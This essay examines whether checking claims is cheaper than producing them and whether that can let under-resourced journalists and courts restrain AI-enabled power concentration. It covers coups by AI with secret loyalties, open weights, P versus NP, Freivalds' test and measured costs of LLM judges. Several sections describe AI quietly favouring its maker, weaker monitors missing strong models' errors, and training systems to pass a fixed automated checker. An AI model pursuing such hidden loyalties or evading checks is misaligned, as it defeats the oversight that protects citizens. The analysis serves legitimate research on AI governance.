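# Is Checking a Claim Cheaper Than Producing It, and Can That Limit Power?

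## The argument that cheap checking can limit power

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A finished sudoku takes a minute to verify, even if solving it took an hour, and a student can follow in an afternoon a proof that took years to find. Computer scientists formalize this distinction with the classes P and NP, which are roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. The same difference might help limit power. Artificial intelligence (AI) requires large amounts of computation, and governments and big technology companies can afford far more of it than anyone else. Some of them may use it to abuse their power. If exposing an abuse takes much less than committing one, journalists, courts, opposition parties and ordinary citizens might restrain them with a small fraction of their resources.

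Compute usually means the amount of calculation an actor can run, and the hardware or money that buys it. The power-holder is the government, company or group whose conduct is in question, and a checker is any outside person or body that tries to expose an abuse, usually with much less compute. Checking (or verifying) here means only deciding whether an existing claim is correct, given the evidence offered for it. Generating means producing a claim, a document or a plan. Searching means looking for evidence that nobody has supplied, and much of what people call checking is searching.

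### How AI could help a small group take power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a reporter. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could end this dependence. By advanced AI they mean systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and they say the AI of April 2025 fell far short of that.

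They name three risk factors. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an army or a ministry while working for somebody else. And a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest systems.

Exclusive access to AI capabilities is the risk factor that matters most for checkers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. They doubt that capabilities will be shared so evenly. Rising training costs push out smaller developers, and they cite an estimate of over a billion dollars for the largest training run by the start of 2027. A project that automates AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals, or a government might merge the leading projects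 on security grounds. Inside a project, executives or heads of state could demand unrestricted access, and AI systems could replace the researchers who need access today.

They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, each working day and night. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI systems will by then get as much thinking out of a given amount of calculation as the human brain does. But the argument would point the same way with far fewer copies, because a newspaper with five reporters would struggle against even a few thousand tireless experts.

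Restricted access already exists in a milder form. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had unprecedented capabilities for cyberattacks, and access to it was limited. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that such restrictions further concentrate power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies. The restriction may have a good safety reason, but it still leaves people without access with weaker tools.

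Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also discuss backsliding, in which an elected leader dismantles the limits on his own power from within. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents or watch many more people. Abuses like these tend to come one at a time, each with an official justification, so reporters and courts are well suited to examining them.

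The power-holder is also more likely to be a government than the attention on AI companies suggests. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted under the name nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. That figure deserves little weight, because it combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but the breakdown is more useful. It attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The low figure for companies therefore already assumes a capable checker, and citizens facing their own government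 have no comparable one.

### What open weights give a checker

A checker who wants to use AI needs a model that the power-holder cannot switch off or listen in on. Open-weight models meet this need because their developers publish the weights, which Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* describes as the billions of numerical settings that a model acquires in training. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which well over a hundred companies signed, defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. With a closed model, the user sends each question to the company's servers.

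For people under authoritarian governments, this difference can be a matter of life and death. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein (2026) describes a dissident who plans a protest overnight with an AI assistant on her own laptop. He points out that if she had used a commercial service, the authorities could have asked the company for her queries, or a spy could have stolen them. Gladstein is an advocate who works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI tools, but he is writing about people he has worked with.

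A model that anyone can download can still be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3, one of the leading open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the working memory of an ordinary laptop. The chip maker AMD (2026) published instructions for running it, and the configuration its engineers validated used eight data-centre processors to run one copy. Gladstein concedes that local AI is still at an early stage and that the models small enough for a phone are too weak for the personal agents that activists need. A checker can rent bigger machines, but then the work depends on somebody else's hardware again, and the rent comes out of the checker's budget.

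A laboratory or a state can also run thousands of copies of a strong model on thousands of tasks at once, while a newsroom with the same weights might run one. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this the "compute divide" and puts the gap between the few organisations with frontier-scale capacity and everyone else at orders of magnitude. Training is even further out of reach. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who hold a model's weights can use it but cannot improve on it the way a leading laboratory can. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues from democratic theory that outsiders need open-weight frontier models to audit AI, but that these are not enough because the compute for training remains scarce. Even the industry letter, which argues for open weights throughout, calls for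 governments to widen access to compute.

So publishing weights does a lot to narrow the gap in quality between the models that each side can use. Alexander estimates that the best open model is about six months behind the best closed one and thinks this lag has held steady for several years. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that six months could become a very long time if AI starts to speed up its own development. But publishing weights does almost nothing about the gap in how much work each side can do with its models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about the whole open ecosystem, where compute, data and expertise create their own hierarchies.

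### The premises

The hope that cheap checking can limit power is a hope that this remaining difference does not matter much. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Abuses of power leave evidence.
2. Checking that evidence costs less than committing the abuse.
3. So a checker with little compute and an open model can still expose the abuse.
4. Exposure restrains the power-holder.

If all of this is right, a power-holder can own a thousand times more compute than its critics and still have to behave.

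The opening premise, that abuses of power leave evidence, is plausible for abuses that affect the outside world, such as when money moves, officials sign contracts or police arrest people. It is less secure than it used to be, because much of the evidence in past scandals came from human subordinates, and an AI workforce doesn't include any.

Premise 2 is easy to misread. The abuse itself may take almost no effort, as when a minister corrupts a tender with one phone call. The effort goes into the cover, meaning the documents and justifications that make the abuse look like ordinary business, and AI makes those easy to generate. Checking can also be cheaper and still be unaffordable. If a government spends a billion dollars on a secret programme and an outsider could establish what it did for fifty million, the premise holds, but no newspaper has fifty million dollars to spend on one story.

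Checking a claim about an AI system can take nearly as many resources as the original work. If a company says that its newest model is safe, or that a training method produced a certain result, an outsider may have to repeat the training to test the claim. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce, scrutinise or challenge claims about the most advanced systems.

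The step to premise 3 does not follow, because evidence can exist without being available to the checker. Premise 4 is a claim about politics, so no fact about how much computation a task requires could establish it.

### Five stages in one invented case

The word "expose" covers several tasks. Somebody has to notice that something may be wrong, search for evidence, check it, and convince others, and then somebody, usually somebody else, has to act. Compute affects each task differently, as an invented case shows.

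A transport ministry steers road contracts to firms that belong to the minister's friends. Officials used to write the tenders, and now an AI system does. It words each tender so that a friendly firm fits the requirements best, and it gives reasons that would satisfy anyone who read only that tender.

An outsider must first notice that something may be wrong, and no single award gives cause for suspicion. A local reporter might wonder about a builder who never seems to lose. She could also have an open model search every award the ministry has published for patterns, which would help a small newsroom. But the ministry can run the same test before publishing and spread the contracts over enough friendly firms that no pattern shows.

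Suppose she notices anyway. She now has to search for the firms' owners, who are hidden behind holding companies in countries with closed registers. The ministry has the scoring sheets and the emails, but it answers her requests for records late or sends her a huge number of irrelevant files. Her model can help her sort through the files, but no amount of compute will give her access to the closed registers.

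Then a clerk sends her a list of shareholders and an early draft of one tender, with comments on it from the owner of the firm that later won. Now she only has to check whether the names match and whether the comments predate the public announcement. She can do this in an evening with a modest model or by hand, and the ministry's data centres can't change whether two names are the same. The argument fits this stage well. It is harder to check whether the documents are genuine, and she will probably decide that based on what she knows of the clerk.

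Convincing others is harder. The ministry denies everything, releases a long technical defence of each award and sends a tailored reply to every newspaper that asks. Most readers will never look at the documents. Easy checking still helps, because a rival paper can repeat the comparison without trusting the reporter. Some AI researchers hope to help weak judges further by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of them.

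Last, a prosecutor has to bring charges, a court has to cancel the contracts, or voters have to remove the minister. If the minister chose the prosecutor and the election is years away, the road contracts will still go to his friends even if everyone knows about them.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay on AI and autocracy, describes China's Zero Trust system, which compared records across more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The case shows that a checker can notice, search and check successfully and still be stopped from acting on the results. It doesn't show what outsiders could find, because the state was inspecting its own officials and had far better access to records than any reporter would.

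### Who finds the argument attractive, and who doubts it

The argument appeals most to people who already work with few resources against strong opponents. Gladstein believes that AI assistants let small groups of activists do the work of much larger ones, and he lists journalists and election monitors among those who need models they can run in private. His case rests more on privacy and extra hands than on the cost of checking, but it needs something like premise 3 to be true. The signatories of the industry letter make a related claim about security, that open models let many teams find and fix flaws a single company might miss. Most of the doubters write about the concentration of power. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares auditors to police officers, who need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI makes fraud subtler, faster and far more common, auditors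 may need AI of their own to keep up. Hadshar, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, said it was not clear that checks and balances which evolved over centuries at human speed will carry over to AI speed. She, Davidson and Finnveden also expect that auditors with weaker AI than the leading company may miss secret loyalties. The three propose transparency, shared access to strong models and protection for whistleblowers, all of which give the checker more to work with, whereas the argument from cheap checking depends on the checker managing with less. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours raises a similar worry in *Extreme power concentration*, which describes an invented scenario where a company's AI quietly favours its maker and the traces are too subtle for less advanced models to detect. The same article also gives reasons why power might stay distributed, including that voters, civil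 society and the media will fight hard to keep the power they have, as long as they can tell what is going on.

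## When checking is provably easier than finding

The premise that checking takes less work than committing an abuse owes much of its appeal to puzzles such as sudoku, where a solution is usually easier to check than to find. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, turns this intuition into definitions and theorems. Some of the theorems help a checker with little compute, but they don't cover all the claims the argument depends on.

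### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no questions. They would call "Does this sudoku have a solution?" a problem, and each particular grid an instance of it. A computer solves an ordinary nine-by-nine grid almost at once, but theorists want to know how fast the work grows as the grids get bigger, so they allow grids of any size.

P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems where every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a sudoku, the certificate is the finished grid, which a computer checks by going through the rows, columns and boxes once and comparing the grid with the numbers printed in the puzzle. Every problem in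 P is also in NP, because a computer can solve it in polynomial time without a certificate.

If a sudoku has no solution, there is no completed grid to show as proof. The class coNP contains the problems where every instance with the answer "no" has a short certificate. Some impossible sudokus are easy to spot, for example when the printed numbers already include two fives in one row. But nobody knows a type of short certificate that works for all of them, and in general the checker may have to rule out a huge number of attempts.

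Factoring is a problem where both yes and no answers have short certificates. For example, 8,633 has no divisor between 2 and 50, and the certificate is its prime factorization, 89 × 97. The checker multiplies the two numbers and confirms that both are prime, which computers do quickly even for very long numbers. Because the two primes multiply to exactly 8,633, no other prime divides it. Every divisor except 1 is therefore 89, 97 or their product, so none is below 89. Yet nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of a number with thousands of digits.

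Whether P and NP are the same class is the best-known open problem in computer science. If they were the same, every answer that is quick to check would also be quick to find. According to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), most researchers suspect that they differ, but nobody had proven it. The complexity theorist Michael Sipser told the magazine that there was "no road map".

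In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that a central NP problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The Standard's interview *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains that the claims do not resolve P versus NP even if they hold up. In November the two companies published proofs about VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that these do not imply that P differs from NP either, although the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of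 that might not be far off.

Whether P equals NP matters less to someone checking claims than its fame suggests, because solutions to NP problems can by definition be checked quickly either way. It remains unproven that finding those solutions is hard. A fast practical method for solving NP problems would help them search for evidence, but it would also make digital signatures easy to forge, so signatures would no longer show who issued a document. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* lists signatures among the things at risk, and cites the cryptographer Nicky Mouha's caution that a mathematical proof alone would break nothing until somebody had a fast enough algorithm.

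### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks the product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, with less arithmetic than computing it takes, and the saving is easy to count. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in running a modern AI model. Each entry in the product of two n-by-n matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a trillion when n = 10,000.

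Suppose somebody claims that the matrix C is the product of the matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and separately C by r. If the two final lists differ, C is certainly wrong.

A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the claimed C has 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), the checker gets (41, 93) from A and B but (41, 94) from C, so she catches the error. With r = (1, 0), she gets (19, 43) both times, because the zero removes the column containing the error. She catches the error with two of the four possible lists.

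A wrong product passes the test with probability at most one half, however large the matrices are. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. The test passes exactly when D times r is zero. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) starts from the fact that multiplying D by r adds up a selection of D's columns, since each 1 in r keeps a column and each 0 drops it. If C is wrong, some column of D is not all zeros. Whatever the other selected columns add up to, keeping this column and dropping it are equally likely and give different sums, at most one of which can be zero.

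One round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, according to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017), or about 3 × 10⁸ ordinary multiplications for n = 10,000. Twenty rounds with fresh random lists take about 6 × 10⁹, roughly 170 times fewer than the schoolbook method. A wrong product passes all twenty with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The saving grows with n, but for matrices smaller than 60 by 60, twenty rounds take more work than repeating the multiplication. The checker can also make each round more reliable by drawing the entries of r from a larger range. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the test to the computations of language models, works in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, where a wrong product passes a single round with probability at most one divided by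 the number of elements.

The person who produced C must not know r in advance. Anyone who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. An older method of finding errors in matrix products compares fixed checksums, and *Gaussian Variant* notes that infinitely many patterns of error satisfy them. This is a minor problem for hardware faults but a serious one if an opponent chooses the errors. The reporter's search for patterns in the road contracts had the same weakness.

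The saving also depends on what the claim is about. *Maverick* notes that for a claim about a matrix times a single list of numbers, the test takes as much work as the multiplication. A checker with many such claims about one matrix can compute a random combination of its rows once and reuse it as long as she keeps it secret, so each check takes very little work. But she needs the matrix to do this, and if it contains the weights of a closed model, only the company has it.

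The test does not work for some kinds of matrix multiplication. One variant, used in route planning, adds where the ordinary product multiplies and takes the minimum where it adds, so it combines two tables of distances into a table of the shortest two-leg trips. Checking these products seems much harder, according to *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016). The proof above subtracts C from the true product, but no operation undoes a minimum the way subtraction undoes addition. Naming the stopover makes it easy to show that a trip of the claimed length exists, but it is hard to show that no other stopover gives a shorter trip.

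Even for ordinary matrices, it was unproven before late 2026 that multiplying needs a higher exponent than checking. For n-by-n matrices, the schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps, the best method published by then about n^2.37, and the test about n^2. Nobody had ruled out an exponent of 2 for multiplication, and many researchers expected it. The advantage of checking would then almost vanish in theory. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, Root.cz reports. The main claims have machine-checkable versions, but leading mathematicians had not reviewed them that month. If the result holds, checking a large matrix product provably takes fewer steps than computing it, but the theoretical gap grows only with the fourth root of n. That factor is 10 for n = 10,000, before counting the large overheads that keep the fastest theoretical methods out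 of use.

### Proving an abuse and proving that there was none

Freivalds' test needs no certificate beyond the product itself. The claims a journalist checks usually do need one, such as the clerk's draft tender in the road contracts case. Proving that the ministry steered a contract resembles proving a yes answer to an NP problem, because one example is enough. The definition of NP assumes that somebody supplies the example, as the clerk did. Without that help, the journalist has to search for it, which takes work of its own.

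The claim that the ministry never steered a contract covers every tender, payment and phone call, so no single document can establish it. A route through Sweden shows how much harder it can be to prove a claim about every case than to check one example. In March 2003, according to Eurasia Review, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could check the length by adding up the distances. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better route could save at most 69 units. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one processor, to show that Helsgaun's route was the shortest.

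A ministry's records are easier to search than routes, if the checker has all of them. Checking 40,000 awards one by one takes 40,000 times as long as checking one, which is tedious but feasible for a computer. The work can grow enormously if the abuse is visible only in a combination. Among 100 firms, a minister might be favouring any of about 17 trillion groups of ten. Some statistical methods avoid trying every group, but they find the patterns that somebody thought to look for.

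Random samples often catch common abuses but usually miss rare ones. If one award in a hundred is corrupt, a random sample of 300 contains at least one corrupt award about 95% of the time. If only one in 40,000 is corrupt, the same sample misses it more than 99% of the time. Freivalds' test does much better because its arithmetic mixes every entry of the matrix into the result, so a single wrong entry among 100 million has an even chance of showing up in each round. Public records aren't mixed this way, but some later proof systems rely on rewriting a whole computation so that an error anywhere spreads.

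A complete list can also make it easier to check that something is absent, as it does for the factors of 8,633. If a ministry publishes a list of all its payments and the total matches what left the treasury, nobody can have omitted a payment without falsifying something else. Nobody has such a total for phone calls, so an outsider can use a recording to establish that a minister made a particular call, but must take it on trust that the minister didn't.

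Being able to check an example easily is enough for a critic who wants to expose an abuse, because the critic can stop at the first good example. It helps citizens less when they want assurance that there is no abuse to expose. Ruling out secret loyalties in an AI system is a problem of this harder kind. "This system serves only the army" is a claim about its behaviour on all possible inputs, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces there are 10⁵⁰ inputs that are only ten pieces long. One input that makes the system betray the army would refute the claim, but someone would have to find it.

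### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people infer too much from the belief that P differs from NP. NP contains only problems whose yes answers are easy to check, so this belief supports only the claim that finding can be harder than checking among problems where checking is easy. He calls that a less impressive claim.

His counterexample, from outside NP, is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. A beginner can do this in a minute, but checking whether a given program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program, however much compute it uses.

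Several readers objected that the comparison is lopsided, because the writer chooses one easy program while the checker has to handle any program. If the writer must also prove that the program halts, the checker only has to read the proof. A more ordinary example partly survives this objection. Somebody multiplies two huge secret primes and publishes the result, claiming that it is a product of exactly two primes. Producing that claim takes almost no work. A checker who has the primes can confirm it quickly, but without them she faces a problem that no known method solves quickly. A power-holder is often in the same position as the person who chose the primes, since it knows how it made a decision and can keep the reasons secret.

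Another reader argued that checking never has to take more work than generating, because the checker can ignore the evidence and rerun the generator's procedure. This is true when both start from the same information. But rerunning the procedure takes as much compute as the power-holder used, and checking was supposed to limit power without requiring that much.

The most substantial reply came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes more from ordinary work than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He was interested in whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems, and someone who delegates can reject work that is hard to check. If she asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall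 and gets one of 6.000001 inches, she can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. If she wants a program that halts and can't tell whether the one she got does, she can reject it.

Wentworth answered that this works poorly against an adversary, who will look for cases that fool the checker without her noticing. He added that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. Christiano conceded that reviewers don't catch everything but thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. How well such a chance limits power depends on the kind of abuse. A minister who steers fourteen contracts, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure, will more likely than not be exposed at least once, but a group that plans to seize control of a country has to escape exposure only once.

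They also disagreed about how easy it is to confirm a flaw that somebody has already pointed out. Christiano accepts that telling whether software has a security hole is very hard, because the defender has to look everywhere for a hole that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But he argued that once somebody points to a real hole, it's usually easy to confirm. He asked for examples where it isn't, and said that laypeople could easily recognise the entries he had seen in a contest for deceptive code after an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would tend not to notice such examples even if they were common, and he took the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a correct objection. Juries may go wrong for many other reasons. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten, and settling disputes about software by carrying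 out the attack. A few contest entries that people wrote are weak evidence about what a strong AI system could hide, but anybody can run his test.

### When the checker cannot refuse

Christiano advises sending back what you can't check, but refusal protects the checker only if the power-holder needs something from her. Someone who delegates a program can refuse to run it, and she loses some time. When a ministry awards a contract, a newspaper can refuse to believe an explanation it finds impossible to follow, but the builders will still start work.

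Some institutions create that need. An auditor can decline to sign the accounts, and a parliament can withhold next year's budget. A court can require the state to prove its case before taking someone's land, so that submitting masses of unreadable documents counts against the state. In each case a rule puts the burden of proof on the power-holder, and an official who can refuse applies it. The rule helps the checker more than any saving in compute, because she can demand a certificate and refuse if she doesn't get one. Such officials are among those a leader bent on abuse has most reason to replace.

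Allowing resubmission also carries a risk. Suppose that a justification written by an AI system has a 5% chance of fooling a tired official. With unlimited resubmissions, the ministry has a better than even chance of success after fourteen independent attempts, and each attempt takes almost no effort. With twenty rounds of Freivalds' test, even a thousand attempts to pass off a wrong matrix product have only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once. Human reviewers have a far higher error rate, and the ministry also learns what to change from every rejection that gives reasons. An official can limit this risk by allowing few resubmissions or by charging for them.

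A strict rule also penalizes honest governments. Much of what a health ministry does is hard for outsiders to check, and a public that treated every unclear decision as corrupt would soon ignore the accusation. So outside formal procedures, Christiano's reply is much weaker against a power-holder. His other argument holds up better, because confirming a flaw that somebody has found doesn't require the ministry's cooperation in the same way. The reporter with the clerk's draft tender, for example, can confirm a flaw without having to refuse the ministry anything.

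### Which tasks are easy to check

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts everyday tasks, most of which are neither NP problems nor the halting problem, by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. Writing the code for a website like Instagram takes a team years, but any user can check within minutes whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") is easy to propose but takes years to test.

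The Instagram example is weaker than it looks because a user can check that photos load, but not that the company keeps private messages private. The same work can be easy to check for one property and very hard to check for another, and a power-holder has a strong incentive to invite inspection of the property that is easy to check.

Wei's most useful suggestion for checkers is that preparation can increase their advantage. Marking a competition problem is hard if the marker has to solve it, but trivial with an answer key. Good test cases make code easier to check in the same way, and a public register of company owners would do this for the reporter comparing names. Somebody has to pay for the register first, but every newsroom can then use it.

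He also proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the easier a task's results are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. Training goes best when people agree on the right answer and a computer can score many attempts quickly, accurately and on a graded scale. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a fixed automatic test. A program that scores tenders for signs of corruption meets most of those conditions, so a ministry with a copy could train its own system to produce tenders that score as clean. The reporter is safer if she keeps the test private or changes it unpredictably, for the same reason that Freivalds' checker keeps r secret.

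AI researchers also use the term generation-verification gap to mean that many language models judge answers more accurately than they produce them, which has little to do with the effort each takes. Tim Davidson, Anja Surina and Caglar Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three classes of gap. (Tim Davidson is a different person from Tom Davidson, who wrote about coups.) A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A computational gap is the kind that P and NP describe. They call generation "provably harder" for many such problems, but nobody has proven this for sudoku or any other NP problem of that sort. An aesthetic gap appears when people or models recognise good writing that they could not produce, and it is hard to measure objectively.

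Researchers trained eight small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and further training on unrelated material damaged recall much more than recognition. These results may encourage a checker who can only afford to run models of this size, but recognising a fact from memory is a different task from checking a claim against evidence. Recognition also became unreliable when the researchers replaced a fact in the training material with a new version. The models stated the new answer but continued to confirm both. A reporter who asked such a model about a figure that the ministry had quietly revised might be told that both the old and new numbers were right.

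A model's raw accuracy can mislead anyone using it to check officials. If only one claim in ten is false, a model that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so Davidson and colleagues count only accuracy above that level as useful. They also asked leading closed models about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the facts with the least coverage, and as coverage grew, recognition improved before recall. Local road contracts probably get about as much written attention as old lottery draws, so a model's memory is of little help with the claims a local reporter most needs to check.

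## What generating and checking cost in practice

The theory of P and NP describes how work grows as problems get larger, but a newsroom pays wages and computing fees to check claims. Since 2025, researchers have measured such costs for several kinds of task. Checking cost far less than generating when a computer could test the answer mechanically, and far more when someone had to look for evidence first.

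### Mathematics with an answer key

The widest gap in the checker's favour comes from puzzles that a mathematician designed to be hard to solve but easy to check. Rivin (2026), in *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors*, gave OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini problems about three-by-three matrices of whole numbers. He uses a secret number N and a secret small group of matrices K to generate a handful of new matrices, then multiplies these together repeatedly until some entries are about forty digits long. The solver sees only the scrambled matrices and must find a property of the full set of matrices they generate. Anyone who knows N and K can calculate the answer with a short formula.

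Gemini solved two of the problems in about 30 seconds each, while GPT took 14 minutes on one and 16 on the other. Neither solved a harder problem, whose answer is a 23-digit number. Gemini stopped with an error, and GPT ran for 152 minutes, at a cost of about five dollars, before answering that it did not know. According to Rivin, the checker takes a millisecond or less for every problem.

These were single runs on three problems, and checking in a millisecond requires knowing the secret. The checker compares the final answer with a key and ignores the reasoning, so an outsider without N and K would have as much trouble as the solver. Whoever set the problem has the advantage, as with the two secret primes, and in a dispute over road contracts that person is the minister. Keys can also be wrong. In a set of easier problems, Rivin had recorded 6 as an answer, but GPT gave 12, which turned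 out to be correct.

### Proofs that a computer checks

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems that it said had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, the word pieces AI companies bill for. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the model, of the people who helped prepare the manuscripts, and of the other major problems OpenAI tried and failed to solve.

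The arguments fill 249 pages, but each comes with a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, describes how this works. Lean turns a proof into a form that a small program, the kernel, checks step by step. If the kernel accepts it, the theorem follows from the axioms, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI about the steps in between.

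A reader still has to check that the Lean file doesn't add an axiom that assumes what it should prove, or leave a placeholder for a missing step. Both are easy to find, and noze reports that the ten main files contain neither. It is harder to check that the formal statement means what the title claims. A person has to compare it with the original conjecture, because if the translation is wrong, the kernel would accept a correct proof of a different statement. OpenAI listed twelve formal statements for this purpose, so the reader can compare those instead of reading 249 pages. At publication, the project's files listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

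A person can also accept a proof without understanding it. Because there was a Lean version, Henry Yuen, who had worked for years on one of the ten problems, presumed the new proof was correct. He thought checking the calculations himself might take an afternoon, but that he would still not know why the approach made sense.

Formal proof also moves the work of convincing people from the readers to the author. When an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem in May 2026, nine mathematicians examined the argument and wrote a 19-page companion paper. With a Lean file, the author formalises the proof once and anybody can run the check again. A power-holder has no reason to take on that work voluntarily, and most accusations against one, such as "the minister favoured his friends", have no formal version that both sides would accept.

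### Language models as checkers

Where no formal proof exists, a checker can ask a language model to judge a solution. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, using each model to solve problems and to judge all the other models' solutions.

On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to judge a solution and 483 to write its own. Accuracy was almost the same either way: GPT-4o answered 95.2% of the problems correctly by itself, and when it only filtered a much smaller model's solutions, 95.4% of those it accepted were correct. Checking therefore used about two-fifths as many tokens as generating, a modest saving compared with Rivin's millisecond. This comparison leaves out the 551 tokens the small model used per solution, which matter little only because a small model takes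 little compute to run.

The token counts don't measure how often the judge is right. An open 72-billion-parameter model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model, but only 17% of those written by a strong one. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A citizen checking a government's claims would usually face the lower detection rate, because the government has the stronger model.

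As judges became more capable, their accuracy on hard mathematics problems levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were judging. When they wrongly rejected a correct solution to one of the hardest problems, their own answer contained a mistake 39% of the time. So part of what Zhou and colleagues measured as checking was generating, and it failed when the judges generated wrong answers. Newer models are better judges, but their mistakes are also more convincing.

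### Code review

Anyone can partly test a program by running it to see whether it crashes. But someone usually has to read the code to find out whether it also does something it shouldn't. Software companies therefore have engineers review each other's changes, known as pull requests, before adding them to the product.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of changes they completed with the help of AI, and they did so ten months later. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

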